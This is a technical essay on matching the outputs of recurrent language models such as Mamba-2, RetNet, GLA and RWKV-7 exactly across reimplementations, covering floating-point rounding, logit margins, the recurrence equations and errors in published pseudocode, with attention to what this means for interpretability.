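# Token-exact inference of Mamba-2, RWKV-7, xLSTM, GLA and RetNet, and why it matters for interpretability

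## Recurrent language models and what it means to match one exactly

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. To generate text, the program picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs again. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the token with the highest logit, so in theory each prompt has exactly one continuation.

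Most language models are transformers. A transformer's attention layers compare each new token with all the earlier ones, and to avoid recomputing the past they keep an entry for every token in a key-value (KV) cache, which grows with the text. Mamba-2, RWKV-7, xLSTM, gated linear attention (GLA) and RetNet are recurrent instead. Each layer folds the past into a state, a block of numbers whose size is the same after ten tokens as after ten thousand. One step of Mamba-2 looks like this, in the notation of *ReplaySSM*, a description of a faster way to run such models:

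Sₜ = aₜSₜ₋₁ + Δₜvₜkₜᵀ  (update)

yₜ = Sₜqₜ  (readout)

The layer computes the vectors vₜ, kₜ and qₜ and the single numbers aₜ and Δₜ from its current input. It shrinks the old state by the decay factor aₜ, adds the table of products of v and k, and multiplies the result by q to get the output. *Compiler-First State Space Duality and Portable O(1) Autoregressive Caching* (Santoni and Thapar, 2026) runs five published Mamba-2 models in which each head (one of several parallel copies of this computation inside a layer) keeps a state of 64 by 128 numbers. A short convolution mixes each input with the three before it, which also requires a small buffer. The buffer counts as part of the state because the next step cannot run without it.

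Because its size is fixed, the summary loses information. A transformer can discard its last few tokens by moving a pointer back in its cache, but a recurrent layer that has overwritten its state can't recover the earlier one unless the software kept a copy of it or the recent inputs.

### Prefill, decode steps and fused kernels

Generation has two phases, prefill and decoding. Prefill processes the whole prompt in one call. For Mamba-2, prefill is usually chunkwise. Santoni and Thapar cut the sequence into blocks of 256 tokens, compute all positions inside a block with large matrix multiplications, and pass a state from each block to the next. They store the state after the last block, and decoding starts from it. Each decode step takes one new token, updates the convolution buffer, applies the recurrence above once, and outputs logits for the next token.

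The two phases compute the same function in exact arithmetic, and a model could also process its prompt one token at a time. But they are different programs, so a rewrite can get one right and the other wrong, for instance by passing the decode step a convolution buffer that is off by one position.

Fast implementations of either phase use fused kernels, GPU programs that do several operations in one pass without storing the intermediate results. Moving numbers to and from GPU memory often takes longer than the arithmetic, so there is a strong incentive not to write the state out. *ReplaySSM* goes furthest in avoiding this. With an empty starting state and one token, the output is (vkᵀ)q, which equals v(kᵀq). In the second form, kᵀq is a single number, and the table vkᵀ never has to be built. The method keeps an old copy of the state and a buffer of recent inputs, computes most outputs the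 second way, and rebuilds the state only when the buffer fills up (a buffer of eight tokens worked best for one model family). On most steps, then, Sₜ is not in memory for a researcher to inspect.

### Rounding and the order of addition

The two bracketings agree only up to rounding error. Computers store most real numbers in floating point, as a fixed number of significant digits (the mantissa) and an exponent that sets the position of the point. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives a three-digit decimal example: 1230 + 23.4 is 1253.4, which the format rounds to 1250. Each addition may lose digits this way, and what is lost depends on the earlier additions.

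*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the consequence with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bfloat16, a format that language models use. The next bfloat16 number above 1 is about 1.0078.

- Add the small ones first and they make 0.0043. That is more than half a step, so adding 1.0 gives 1.0078.
- Start with 1.0 + 0.0016 and the sum rounds back to 1.0. Adding 0.0027 rounds back to 1.0 again.

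In float32 both orders give the same answer for these numbers, though not for all numbers. The formats that matter here differ mostly in how many mantissa bits they store:

| Format | Stored mantissa bits | Largest relative rounding error | Decimal digits, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 (FP32) | 23 | 0.00000006 | 7 |
| TF32 | 10 | 0.0005 | 3 |
| float16 (FP16) | 10 | 0.0005 | 3 |
| bfloat16 (BF16) | 7 | 0.004 | 2 |

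TF32 is a mode for matrix multiplication on NVIDIA GPUs. The stored numbers stay in float32, but the hardware rounds the inputs to 10 mantissa bits before multiplying them. A program that appears to use float32 throughout may therefore have only three decimal digits of precision in its matrix multiplications, so Santoni and Thapar switched TF32 off for their correctness tests.

None of this makes a GPU random. Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same data and got the same bits every time. But the way the software splits up a long sum depends partly on the shapes of the matrices, so the same row can give a different result when multiplied alone than when multiplied alongside 2,048 others. Prefill and decode use matrices of very different shapes, so their results can differ. Changing the numerical precision can also change a repeatable program's output.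 *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan et al., 2026) reports that TinyLlama, a small transformer, reproduced its own bfloat16 output on every prompt, but that this output matched its float16 output on only 41 of 100 maths problems.

Splitting a fused kernel into separate steps also adds rounding error, at least in low precision. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, compared fused attention with a textbook version that writes out each intermediate table, using a 7-billion-parameter transformer and 500 prompts. Switching versions never changed the most likely token in float32, but changed it on 8% of prompts in bfloat16, because the textbook version rounds the attention table to bfloat16 between two multiplications while the fused version keeps it in float32. They tested attention rather than recurrent layers, but the same mechanism would apply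 to any rewrite that stores in bfloat16 what the original kernel kept in float32.

### Four levels of agreement

Given all this, "the rewrite matches the original" can mean at least four things.

- *Bitwise agreement*: every stored number is identical.
- *Agreement within tolerance*: every number differs from its counterpart by less than a stated bound.
- *Token-exact*: greedy decoding yields the same token sequence as the reference implementation, on stated prompts and up to stated lengths.
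- *Equal perplexity*: both programs find a fixed text equally predictable, to the number of digits reported.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token of a text, given the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

A model that spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens at each position, the right one among them, would have a perplexity of 20.

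Bitwise agreement is the strongest kind of match. If two programs produce bit-for-bit identical logits at every step, they also produce the same perplexity, and the same tokens if they break ties the same way. This is realistic only when both programs do the same arithmetic in the same order.

If no logit is off by more than e, the log-probability of any token is off by at most 2e, with up to e from its own logit and up to e from the log of the softmax total. With e = 0.0002, a perplexity of 20 is accurate to within about 0.008. The greedy tokens may still differ if the leading candidates' logits are close enough.

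Token-exactness doesn't guarantee agreement at either of the numerical levels. Doubling every logit leaves the highest one highest, so greedy output is unchanged, but the probabilities and the perplexity change. Internal values can differ even when the logits are bitwise equal. Suppose a rewrite of a Mamba-2 layer doubles every kₜ and halves every qₜ, perhaps because it applies a scaling constant to one where the reference applies it to the other. Its state is then exactly twice the reference's at every step, but the output is the same. Doubling and halving change only the exponent of a binary floating-point number, so the outputs match to the last bit unless a value overflows or underflows. A claim of agreement therefore has to specify which numbers were compared.

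Equal perplexity is the weakest of the four. Perplexity is averaged over a whole text, so errors in opposite directions cancel, and it depends on the probability of the text's actual next token rather than on which token ranks highest. Accuracy, also an average, can hide changes in the same way. When Du and colleagues compared bfloat16 with float16 on a 3-billion-parameter transformer, accuracy on 100 maths problems was 27% in one format and 28% in the other, although 19 problems had switched between right and wrong. Because a perplexity run has the whole text in advance, it can also score the text with the prefill code alone, and then it doesn't test the decode step.

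### The margin rule

A simple inequality connects tolerance to tokens. Write z for the reference's logits and ẑ for the rewrite's, and suppose no logit is off by more than e. Let g be the gap between the highest reference logit, z₁, and the second highest. In the rewrite the leader has fallen by at most e, so ẑ₁ ≥ z₁ − e. Any rival v has risen by at most e, so ẑᵥ ≤ zᵥ + e. Subtracting,

ẑ₁ − ẑᵥ ≥ (z₁ − zᵥ) − 2e ≥ g − 2e.

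If g is larger than 2e, the right-hand side is positive and the leader still has the highest logit. Wu and Xu prove a slightly more general rule that depends only on the spread between the largest and smallest logit errors, since adding the same error to every logit does not change which one is largest.

Two measured error sizes for Mamba-2, both from Santoni and Thapar, give a feeling for the scale. Different orders of addition in float32 produced differences of about 0.0002. The greedy token is then safe wherever the gap exceeds 0.0004, which is to say wherever the first candidate is at least 1.0004 times as probable as the second. Computing the decay factor in bfloat16 instead produced a largest error of 0.013. The safe gap rises to 0.026, or a probability ratio of about 1.026. If two tokens shared all the probability, that would be a split of 50.65% to 49.35%. Near-ties of that kind are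 uncommon at any single step, but over thousands of steps they will turn up. (Strictly, e has to cover the whole vocabulary, and the float32 tolerance test compared only the first 256 logits.)

When the gap is below 2e, the token could change but won't necessarily do so. For a gap just under 2e to close, the leader has to fall by nearly e while a rival rises by nearly as much. Du and colleagues state the exact condition, which is that some rival's error must exceed the leader's error by more than the gap between them. In practice, changes do cluster at the small gaps where the rule allows them. Wu and Xu compared the first generated token under five float16 and bfloat16 set-ups that used fused attention with a float32 reference on 500 prompts. Every change was among the 39 prompts with a gap below 0.25. The median gap was 2.31.

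Exact ties are a particular problem at low precision. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two logits in that range are either equal or at least 0.125 apart, even if they would differ by less at higher precision. Of the 59 TinyLlama prompts on which Du and colleagues found that bfloat16 and float16 outputs diverged, 30 had a gap of exactly zero at that step. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compared greedy runs on different types of GPU and found a median gap of 0.125 at the first differing token in bfloat16, the same as the spacing between 16 and 32. A test that aims at an e of 0.0002 needs float32 logits, since storing them in bfloat16 can by itself introduce errors hundreds of times larger.

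### Why one changed token changes the rest

As long as both programs output the same token, the next step starts from the same text and the margin rule applies again. If the gap exceeds 2e at every step of the reference's continuation, and e bounds the error at every step, the whole continuation is token-exact. In a recurrent model, e is not guaranteed to bound the error at every step, because small errors in the state carry over from one step to the next.

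Once a single token differs, the two programs continue different texts, because each feeds its own choice back in as input. In a recurrent model the new token also enters the state, where its effect may fade but nothing removes it. Thinking Machines asked a large transformer about Richard Feynman a thousand times with greedy decoding and got 80 distinct answers. All the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Of Du and colleagues' 59 diverging prompts, 24 produced outputs of different lengths, in one case differing by 236 tokens.

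The share of matching tokens is a poor measure of a rewrite's quality, because a harmless near-tie ruins the score at token 5 but barely affects it at token 500. The position of the first difference and the gap at that position are more informative. Logits after that position are comparable only if both programs receive the same tokens.

A mismatch is more likely to show up in a longer test. If each step had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of changing a token, a 20-token test would pass 98% of the time and a 1,000-token test only 37% of the time. Numerical precision also strongly affects how often outputs diverge. Yuan and colleagues ran a reasoning model under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, with answers of up to 32,768 tokens. Outputs diverged on more than 90% of the maths problems in bfloat16, but on only 2.2% in float32.

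### What interpretability researchers do with a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. For example, a researcher might look for the layer that stores a fact, or the values that carry it forward to the point where the answer appears. This requires hook points, which are named places in the computation where the researcher can read or change a value.

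In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as one about France and one about Italy, copies an internal value from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer moves towards Paris. If it does, that value carried relevant information. Du and colleagues used a similar method, grafting layers and cached values to find where rounding error changes a token, and traced most of the correctable part to the final multiplication that produces the logits. Steering, a related practice, adds a chosen vector to an internal value during generation to push the output in some direction.

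Both techniques use the model's internal values, which can differ between token-exact programs. Adding the same fixed table of numbers to the state would shift the layer's output half as much in the rewrite with the doubled state as in the reference, because the rewrite reads the state with a halved q. The two programs would therefore give different measurements of how strongly the model responds to steering, even though they produce the same tokens on every ordinary prompt.

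## Evidence from the equations: RetNet, GLA and Mamba-2

RetNet and GLA follow the same pattern as the Mamba-2 update in the previous section. At each token the layer shrinks its old state and adds the product of a value and a key. Yau, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix-Scannable Models*, fit all three layers into one template, along with seven others. In the notation of the Mamba-2 equation,

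RetNet: Sₜ = γSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

GLA: Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Diag(αₜ) + vₜkₜᵀ

Mamba-2: Sₜ = aₜSₜ₋₁ + Δₜvₜkₜᵀ

and all three layers then output yₜ = Sₜqₜ. Each column of S belongs to one entry of the key (a key channel), and Diag(αₜ) multiplies every column by its own decay.

RetNet, GLA and Mamba-2 differ in how they set the decay. Each RetNet head has a single decay γ, which is the same for every token and does not change in training (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2023, *Retentive Network*). GLA computes a separate decay for each key channel from the current token (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training*). Mamba-2 also uses the current token, but computes only one decay, aₜ, per head (Dao and Gu, 2024, *Transformers are SSMs*). A Mamba-2 head can therefore clear its whole state at one token by making aₜ close to zero, while a GLA head can clear some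 channels and keep others.

The RetNet and GLA papers write vectors as rows, so the state in their equations is the transpose of the one above. Two correct programs can therefore store states that are transposes of each other. This doesn't affect the tokens, but an element-by-element comparison of the states will fail unless one is transposed first.

### Three ways to compute the same output

Take a scalar decay first, and let vₜ absorb Δₜ. Starting from an empty state, the recurrence gives

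S₁ = v₁k₁ᵀ

S₂ = a₂v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

S₃ = a₃a₂v₁k₁ᵀ + a₃v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ

Every decay since a token arrived has shrunk its contribution. Write L(t,s) for the product aₜaₜ₋₁…aₛ₊₁, with L(t,t) = 1. Then, as Dao and Gu show by induction,

yₜ = Σ L(t,s) (kₛ·qₜ) vₛ, summed over s = 1, …, t.

This formula contains no state, so a program can compute every output at once. In this parallel form, the program makes a table of the dot products between queries and keys, multiplies each entry by the matching decay (zero for tokens that come later), and multiplies the result by the values. The amount of computation grows with the square of the sequence length because the program compares every token with every earlier one.

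For the chunkwise form, let m be the last token of the previous chunk. Any product of decays that begins at or before m splits there: L(t,s) = L(t,m)L(m,s). The contributions of all tokens up to m therefore add up to L(t,m)Sₘ, and

yₜ = L(t,m)Sₘqₜ + Σ L(t,s) (kₛ·qₜ) vₛ, summed over s = m+1, …, t.

The stored state carries information from earlier chunks, and the sum is the parallel form restricted to the current chunk. The equation reduces to the recurrence when each chunk is one token, and to the parallel form when a single chunk covers the whole text.

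An example is a head with one key channel, one value channel, a decay of 0.5, keys and queries all equal to 1, and values of 1, 2 and 4.

- Recurrent: the state becomes 1, then 0.5 × 1 + 2 = 2.5, then 0.5 × 2.5 + 4 = 5.25.
- Parallel: the third output is 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 5.25.
- Chunkwise, in blocks of two: the first block ends with the state 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.5. The second block holds only the third token, which gets 0.5 × 2.5 from the past and 4 from itself, again 5.25.

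Yau and colleagues give the general reason why the three forms agree. Each token can be treated as a pair (E, f), where E is the decay it applies and f is what it adds. Two tokens in a row act like one token with the pair (E₂E₁, f₂ + E₂f₁), and this way of combining pairs is associative. In the example, merging the last two tokens first gives (0.25, 4 + 0.5 × 2) = (0.25, 5), and applying this pair to the state 1 gives 0.25 + 5 = 5.25. The three forms agree exactly for real numbers, but only up to rounding on a computer.

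Sun and colleagues' equation for the chunkwise form weights each value by the decay from its position to the end of the chunk, but their pseudocode adds the key-value products to the state without those weights. In the example, the first chunk would end with the state 1 + 2 = 3 instead of 2.5, and the final output would be 0.5 × 3 + 4 = 5.5. RetNet's subsequent group normalisation does not generally correct this, because the error overweights some tokens relative to others rather than rescaling the whole output. A test whose prompts fit into a single chunk would miss the mistake if it compared only the prefill outputs, because the first chunk's outputs are right and only the state it passes on is wrong.

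Padding can cause a similar failure. Prompts rarely fill a whole number of chunks, and Dao and Gu's PyTorch listing of the chunkwise algorithm stops with an error when they don't. If a program pads the last chunk with zero keys and values, the decay still acts on the state. One padded token in the example would leave a state of 2.625 instead of 5.25, so decoding would start from the wrong state even though every prefill output was correct. Mamba-2 can avoid this with a step size of Δ = 0 for padded tokens, which makes the decay exp(0) = 1 and adds nothing to the state. burn_mamba's *Mamba-2 SSM Block*, part of an unofficial Rust port, pads the sequence after computing the step sizes, so the padded tokens leave the state unchanged. Padding the layer's input instead would generally give those tokens a positive step size.

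GLA needs more care in the parallel form, because its decay differs between channels and so cannot move outside the dot product. Let bₜ be the vector of all the decays up to token t, multiplied together channel by channel. Token s then contributes to output t with the weight

Σ qₜ,c kₛ,c bₜ,c / bₛ,c, summed over the channels c.

Multiplying every query by its b and dividing every key by its b would allow one large matrix multiplication, but Yang and colleagues warn that this is numerically unstable. With a decay of 0.5, dividing a key of 1 by b at the 128th token gives 2¹²⁸, which is too large for float32. They take the difference of the logarithms instead, which is slower, and limit the slowdown by cutting each chunk into sub-chunks. Their algorithm uses half-precision matrix multiplications between sub-chunks and full precision within them. A plain float32 rewrite would normally be more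 accurate than this kernel, but it would not reproduce its output bit for bit.

### A RetNet decode step

With the recurrence settled, most of the remaining work in a port is in the operations around it. For RetNet, Sun and colleagues' equations give this order for one new token:

1. Apply layer normalisation to the input, then multiply it by four matrices to get q, k, v and a gate g.
2. Rotate q and k by an angle that depends on the token's position.
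3. Update the state with the head's γ and compute Sq.
4. Normalise each head's output separately (group normalisation) and join the heads.
5. Multiply by swish(g), where swish(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), then by the output matrix.
6. Add the layer's original input, and pass the sum through a feed-forward network with its own normalisation and its own added input.

The rotation treats a pair of entries as one complex number and multiplies it by e^(inθ) at position n. Queries and keys rotate in opposite directions, so the rotation in their product depends only on the distance n − m between the two tokens. Sun and colleagues write this in two ways. One equation rotates the keys backwards, and another rotates them forwards and conjugates them in the product. A port that rotated the keys backwards and also conjugated them in the product would get n + m instead of n − m. The equations don't specify which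 entries of the real vectors form a pair, so that has to come from the code.

Because of the rotation, a RetNet layer needs a position counter as well as S. The output depends only on the distances between positions, so two ports that start the counter at 0 and 1 would produce the same tokens. Their states would be rotated differently, though, because S stores the keys after rotation. If a port reset the counter to zero between prefill and decoding, the new queries would be at the wrong distance from every stored key, and the outputs would change.

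RetNet has two published formulas for γ. The default sets the heads' values to 1 − 1/32, 1 − 1/64, 1 − 1/128 and so on. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues instead spaced the subtracted fractions evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1/32 and 1/512. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model has a width of 2,048 and query heads of 256 entries, so it has eight heads. Its slowest head would take about 2,840 tokens to lose half of a contribution under the default formula, and about 355 under the experimental one. The two formulas agree when there are exactly five heads, so a small test model with five heads could pass with the wrong formula.

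Models with the same architecture name can also differ in such details. When Yang and colleagues trained RetNet as a baseline for GLA, they replaced its feed-forward network with SwiGLU, the gated network that GLA uses. Sun and colleagues put a special start-of-text token before each training sequence and report that it helped stability and performance. A port that omits this token from the prompt gives the model a different input, even if every equation is right.

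### What group normalisation cancels

Group normalisation subtracts the mean of a head's output and divides by its standard deviation. If every entry of the output is 1.75 times too large, both the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation are 1.75 times too large, and the factor cancels. Sun and colleagues use this to keep the numbers in a convenient range. In the parallel form they divide

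- the dot products by √d, where d is the length of a key;
- each row of the decay table by the square root of its sum;
- each row of the resulting scores by the absolute value of its sum, or by 1 if that is larger.

All of these divide a token's whole head output by one positive number, so the normalised result should stay the same.

The score normalisation does change the values before group normalisation. In the worked example d is 1, so dividing by √d has no effect. The third row of the decay table is 0.25, 0.5, 1, which sums to 1.75. Dividing the row by √1.75 leaves a sum of √1.75, about 1.32, and the last division is by that sum. Together, these two divisions reduce the output by a factor of 1.75, from 5.25 to 3. If the head has a second value channel in which all three values are 1, its output is (5.25, 1.75) without the score normalisation and (3, 1) with it. Group normalisation turns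 both into (1, −1).

A single RetNet program can contain both versions, dividing the rows during prefill but not while decoding. To repeat the divisions while decoding, it would have to keep a running total of the decayed keys, because the sum of a row of scores depends on all of them. Sun and colleagues' recurrent pseudocode keeps no such total and applies group normalisation directly to Sq. The value at a hook point before the normalisation could therefore be 3 during prefill and 5.25 when the program processes the same token step by step. As with the doubled state in the previous section, steering at that point would have different effects in the two cases. Hook points after the normalisation don't have this problem.

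The cancellation is exact only if the normalisation is pure division. In practice programs add a small constant ε to the variance σ² so that they never divide by zero:

normalised x = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε).

Multiplying x by a positive number c before this step gives (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε/c²), so rescaling the scores has the same effect as changing ε. With ε = 0.00001, a common default, the normalised values for the outputs (5.25, 1.75) and (3, 1) differ by about 0.000003. This difference is well within an ordinary tolerance but too large for bitwise agreement.

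Rescaling does change the normalised result for heads with very small outputs. If a head's entries have a standard deviation of 0.003, σ² is about the same size as ε, and the normalised entries have a standard deviation of 0.69. If the program first divides by √256 = 16, as the √d factor requires for RetNet's 256-entry keys, that figure falls to 0.06. Sun and colleagues' statement that the score normalisation leaves the final result unchanged therefore holds only when ε is negligible next to the variance both before and after rescaling. A port meant to be token-exact should copy the score normalisation and the value of ε, unless a check shows that no head has outputs close to this small.

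### A GLA decode step

In Yang and colleagues' equations GLA has neither a rotation nor a short convolution, so S is the only thing it carries from token to token. After layer normalisation the layer computes q, k, v, an output gate and the decay vector

αₜ = σ(xₜW₁W₂ + b)^(1/16),

where σ here is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. W₁ reduces the input to 16 numbers, and W₂ expands these to one per key channel. At a model width of 2,048, with half as many key channels, the two matrices hold 49,152 numbers. A single full matrix would hold about 2.1 million.

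The exponent 1/16 comes from what Yang and colleagues call a temperature, and the word invites a mistake. Elsewhere in language modelling, a temperature divides the input of a softmax or sigmoid. Here it takes a root of the output. For an input of 0 the correct decay is 0.5^(1/16) = 0.958, while dividing inside the sigmoid gives 0.5. After ten tokens, the correct layer would still have 65% of a contribution and the mistaken one 0.1%. (The rank of the gate and its temperature both happen to be 16, so a port that confuses the two settings works until a model uses different values.)

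The layer then updates its state, computes Sq and applies layer normalisation to each head separately. It joins the heads, multiplies them by swish(xₜWᵣ + bᵣ), and applies the output matrix. As in RetNet, normalisation comes before the gate and approximately cancels constant factors. For example, the equations don't divide q by the square root of the key length. A GLA program that does will have smaller values before normalisation, but almost the same output unless those values are small enough for ε to matter.

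One printed equation is probably wrong. Yang and colleagues write the block as

Y = GLA(LN(X)) + X

next X = SwiGLU(LN(Y)) + X

where LN is layer normalisation. Read literally, the second line adds the block's original input X, so the GLA output reaches the next block only through the feed-forward network. RetNet adds Y at this point, as transformers normally do, and GLA very likely does too. Both versions use matrices of the same shapes, so loading the weights would not reveal which is right.

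### A Mamba-2 decode step

Mamba-2 has more parts outside the recurrence than the other two, and Dao and Gu's paper leaves several of them open. They omit the conversion from step size to decay, for example, to simplify the notation, and refer readers to the first Mamba paper. burn_mamba spells the step out:

1. One matrix multiplies the input. The program splits the result, in this order, into a gate z, a block xBC and one number dt per head.
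2. It puts xBC into the convolution buffer, mixes each channel with its three previous values, adds a bias and applies SiLU (another name for swish).
3. It splits the result into x, B and C, which play the parts of v, k and q.
4. The step size is Δ = softplus(dt + bias), where softplus(u) = ln(1 + eᵘ), which is always positive.
5. The decay is a = exp(−Δ · exp(A_log)), where A_log is a number stored for each head.
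6. The state becomes aS + ΔxBᵀ, and the output is y = SC.
7. It adds D·x to y, where D is a learned number per head. This skip term lets the current input bypass the state.
8. It multiplies y by SiLU(z), applies RMS normalisation (division by the root mean square of the entries, followed by a learned scale), and multiplies by the output matrix.

The split in step 1 is easy to get wrong without noticing, because z and x are the same size. With a model width of 768 and burn_mamba's default settings, z has 1,536 entries, xBC has 1,792 (of which x is 1,536) and dt has 24. A port that read x before z would run without an error, but with the gate and the values swapped.

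Sources differ on which values they convolve. Dao and Gu's equations for dividing a layer among several GPUs convolve only x and take B, C and Δ straight from the input. burn_mamba convolves x, B and C together, which gives the model above 1,792 channels to buffer instead of 1,536. The shape of a model's stored convolution weights would show which version it uses, since there is one filter per channel. Correct programs can also differ in buffer size. burn_mamba keeps four values per channel, including the newest, while Santoni and Thapar keep only the three earlier ones. In both cases, the buffer must hold the values from before the convolution and SiLU.

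The bias in step 4 belongs inside the softplus, and leaving it out can make the step size far too large. burn_mamba draws the initial step sizes of new models from between 0.001 and 0.1. To get 0.001 when dt is zero, the bias has to be about −6.9. Without it, the step size would be softplus(0) ≈ 0.69, nearly 700 times larger. Training changes these numbers. burn_mamba also limits Δ to a range after the softplus, but the default range is so wide that the limit hardly ever applies.

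The letter A has three meanings in Mamba-2. The model stores A_log and computes the rate A as −exp(A_log), which is always negative, so the decay exp(ΔA) is always below 1. In most of Dao and Gu's equations, A is the decay itself. In their PyTorch listing, A is the logarithm of the decay, because the code adds up its entries and exponentiates the sums. To get a decay of 0.5, the caller has to pass −0.693. Passing 0.5 would give a factor of e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 per token, and the state would grow. The listing also has no separate input for Δ, so the caller has to multiply x by Δ beforehand.

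The skip term uses x after the convolution, and the program adds it before the gate, so the gate and the normalisation act on it too. Mamba-2 applies the gate first and then normalises, which is the reverse of the order in RetNet and GLA. Dao and Gu point out this difference from RetNet, and burn_mamba follows their order by default, although one comment in its source describes the opposite. Suppose y is (1, 1) and the gate is nearly closed, at 0.1 on both channels. Gating first gives (0.1, 0.1), which the normalisation scales back up to (1, 1). Normalising first leaves (1, 1) unchanged, and the gate then reduces it to (0.1, 0.1). The gate in Mamba-2 therefore controls the balance between channels but has almost no influence on the overall size of the output.

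Dao and Gu also leave the kind of normalisation open, naming LayerNorm, GroupNorm and RMSNorm as possibilities. Their equations for several GPUs use GroupNorm, while burn_mamba applies RMSNorm over all 1,536 entries together in the example model. The same weights give different outputs under these choices because, unlike RMSNorm, LayerNorm subtracts the mean, and splitting the entries into groups changes which of them share a divisor.

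### The decay in Santoni and Thapar's pseudocode

Santoni and Thapar print pseudocode for both prefill and decoding. In both, the decay is

exp(softplus(A_log) · Δ).

Dao and Gu's paper omits this conversion, but it states that the decays lie between 0 and 1. The printed expression is greater than 1 for any positive step size, because softplus is always positive. Yang and colleagues give a formula for Mamba-2 in a table of gates. In the symbols used here, and without biases, it is exp(−softplus(dt) · exp(A_log)), which agrees with burn_mamba. The pseudocode lacks this formula's minus sign and applies softplus to the stored rate instead of the step size.

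Take A_log = 0 and Δ = 0.1. The usual formula gives a decay of exp(−0.1) = 0.905, and after 100 tokens a contribution has shrunk to about 0.00005 of its size. The printed one gives exp(0.0693) = 1.072, and after 100 tokens the same contribution has grown 1,024-fold. (If Δ in the pseudocode means the raw projection, it could be negative, and the factor would then fall below 1. But the pseudocode also multiplies B by Δ, so the layer would write its input into the state with the wrong sign.)

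Restoring the minus sign doesn't fully correct the printed formula. In a head whose rate is 16, the top of burn_mamba's initial range, A_log is 2.77. At Δ = 0.1, this head should keep 20% of its state at each token, but the formula with a minus sign would make it keep 76%. This mistake would be harder to notice than the growing state, because the model would run and its numbers would stay in a reasonable range.

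The decode pseudocode also computes B, C and Δ from the output of the convolution, as the original Mamba did. Dao and Gu moved these projections to the start of the block in Mamba-2, and the prefill pseudocode places them there, so the two halves describe different layers. The prefill pseudocode also omits the convolution, the skip term, the gate and the normalisation before the output matrix. In describing their test of decay precision, Santoni and Thapar write the decay as exp(A_log), which leaves out the step size.

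Santoni and Thapar's program almost certainly does none of this. It loads the published Mamba-2 weights and reproduces the reference perplexities to within 0.0005 on five models, which it could hardly do if its states grew at every token. The errors are therefore in the printed algorithms, which leave out or alter operations that the working code must contain. A port written from the pseudocode would differ from the model they tested.

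## Evidence from the equations: RWKV-7 and xLSTM

RetNet, GLA and Mamba-2 shrink the old state and add a new product to it. RWKV-7 also removes a chosen part of the old state before it adds anything. xLSTM keeps the plain decay and addition, but its exponential input gate can become very large, so it uses a second memory to normalise the output and a running maximum to keep the numbers in range.

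### How RWKV-7 replaces a stored value

A decay weakens everything in a channel, whichever key it belongs to. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, call it "a blunt tool" for this reason. They extend the delta rule, an older method that looks up the value stored under a key, removes some of it and adds some of a new value. In the notation used so far,

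Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(Diag(wₜ) − κ̂ₜ(aₜ ⊙ κ̂ₜ)ᵀ) + vₜk̃ₜᵀ

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. As in GLA, w holds one decay per key channel. The removal key κ̂ has length 1 and selects what to remove, and a, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove in each channel. The new value v goes in under the replacement key k̃. The subtracted matrix has rank one, meaning that it is a single column times a single row. Multiplying out the bracket gives

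Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Diag(wₜ) − (Sₜ₋₁κ̂ₜ)(aₜ ⊙ κ̂ₜ)ᵀ + vₜk̃ₜᵀ.

The product Sₜ₋₁κ̂ₜ is the value that the state currently returns for the removal key, and the middle term subtracts it at that key.

Suppose a head has two key channels and one value channel, so its state is a row of two numbers. The state stores the value 5 under the key p = (0.6, 0.8) and the value 2 under the key q = (0.8, −0.6). Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.

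- The state is 5p + 2q = (4.6, 2.8). Reading it with p gives 4.6 × 0.6 + 2.8 × 0.8 = 5, and reading it with q gives 2.
- Set κ̂ = p, with no decay (w = 1) and full removal (a = 1). The update subtracts 5p = (3, 4) and leaves (1.6, −1.2), which is 2q.
- Adding a new value of 9 under p gives (7, 6). Reading with p now gives 9, and reading with q still gives 2.

A GLA decay could not turn (4.6, 2.8) into (1.6, −1.2), because it would have to multiply the second channel by about −0.43, and decays are positive. In RWKV-7 itself, the entries of a stay below 1 and those of w lie between 0.545 and 1, so the replacement is usually less exact than in the example.

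The order of decay and removal is easy to get wrong. The RWKV-7 equation removes the value that the state held before the decay, but Peng and colleagues describe the steps in words as decaying the state, removing part of the old value, and adding the new one. If w is 0.9 in both channels, the decayed state returns 4.5 for p. The equation subtracts the original 5 and leaves −0.5. A program that decayed first and then looked up the value would subtract 4.5 and leave 0. RWKV-7a, a variant for board games in the same paper, does decay first.

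The two factors in the removal term can't be swapped either. With a = (1, 0), the correct update subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0) and leaves (1.6, 2.8). Putting a on the side that reads the state instead gives (2.94, 0.59). A port can have this error if it stores the state transposed, which is harmless in itself, without also transposing the matrix that multiplies it. The two versions give the same result when all entries of a are equal, so a test with such an a would not catch the error.

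For the parallel and chunkwise forms, the product of decays L(t,s) becomes a product of matrices, whose order matters because matrices don't generally commute. Saving intermediate states also takes extra time. Peng and colleagues timed their kernel on 16,000 tokens at 7.9 milliseconds without storing states and 11.2 milliseconds with them.

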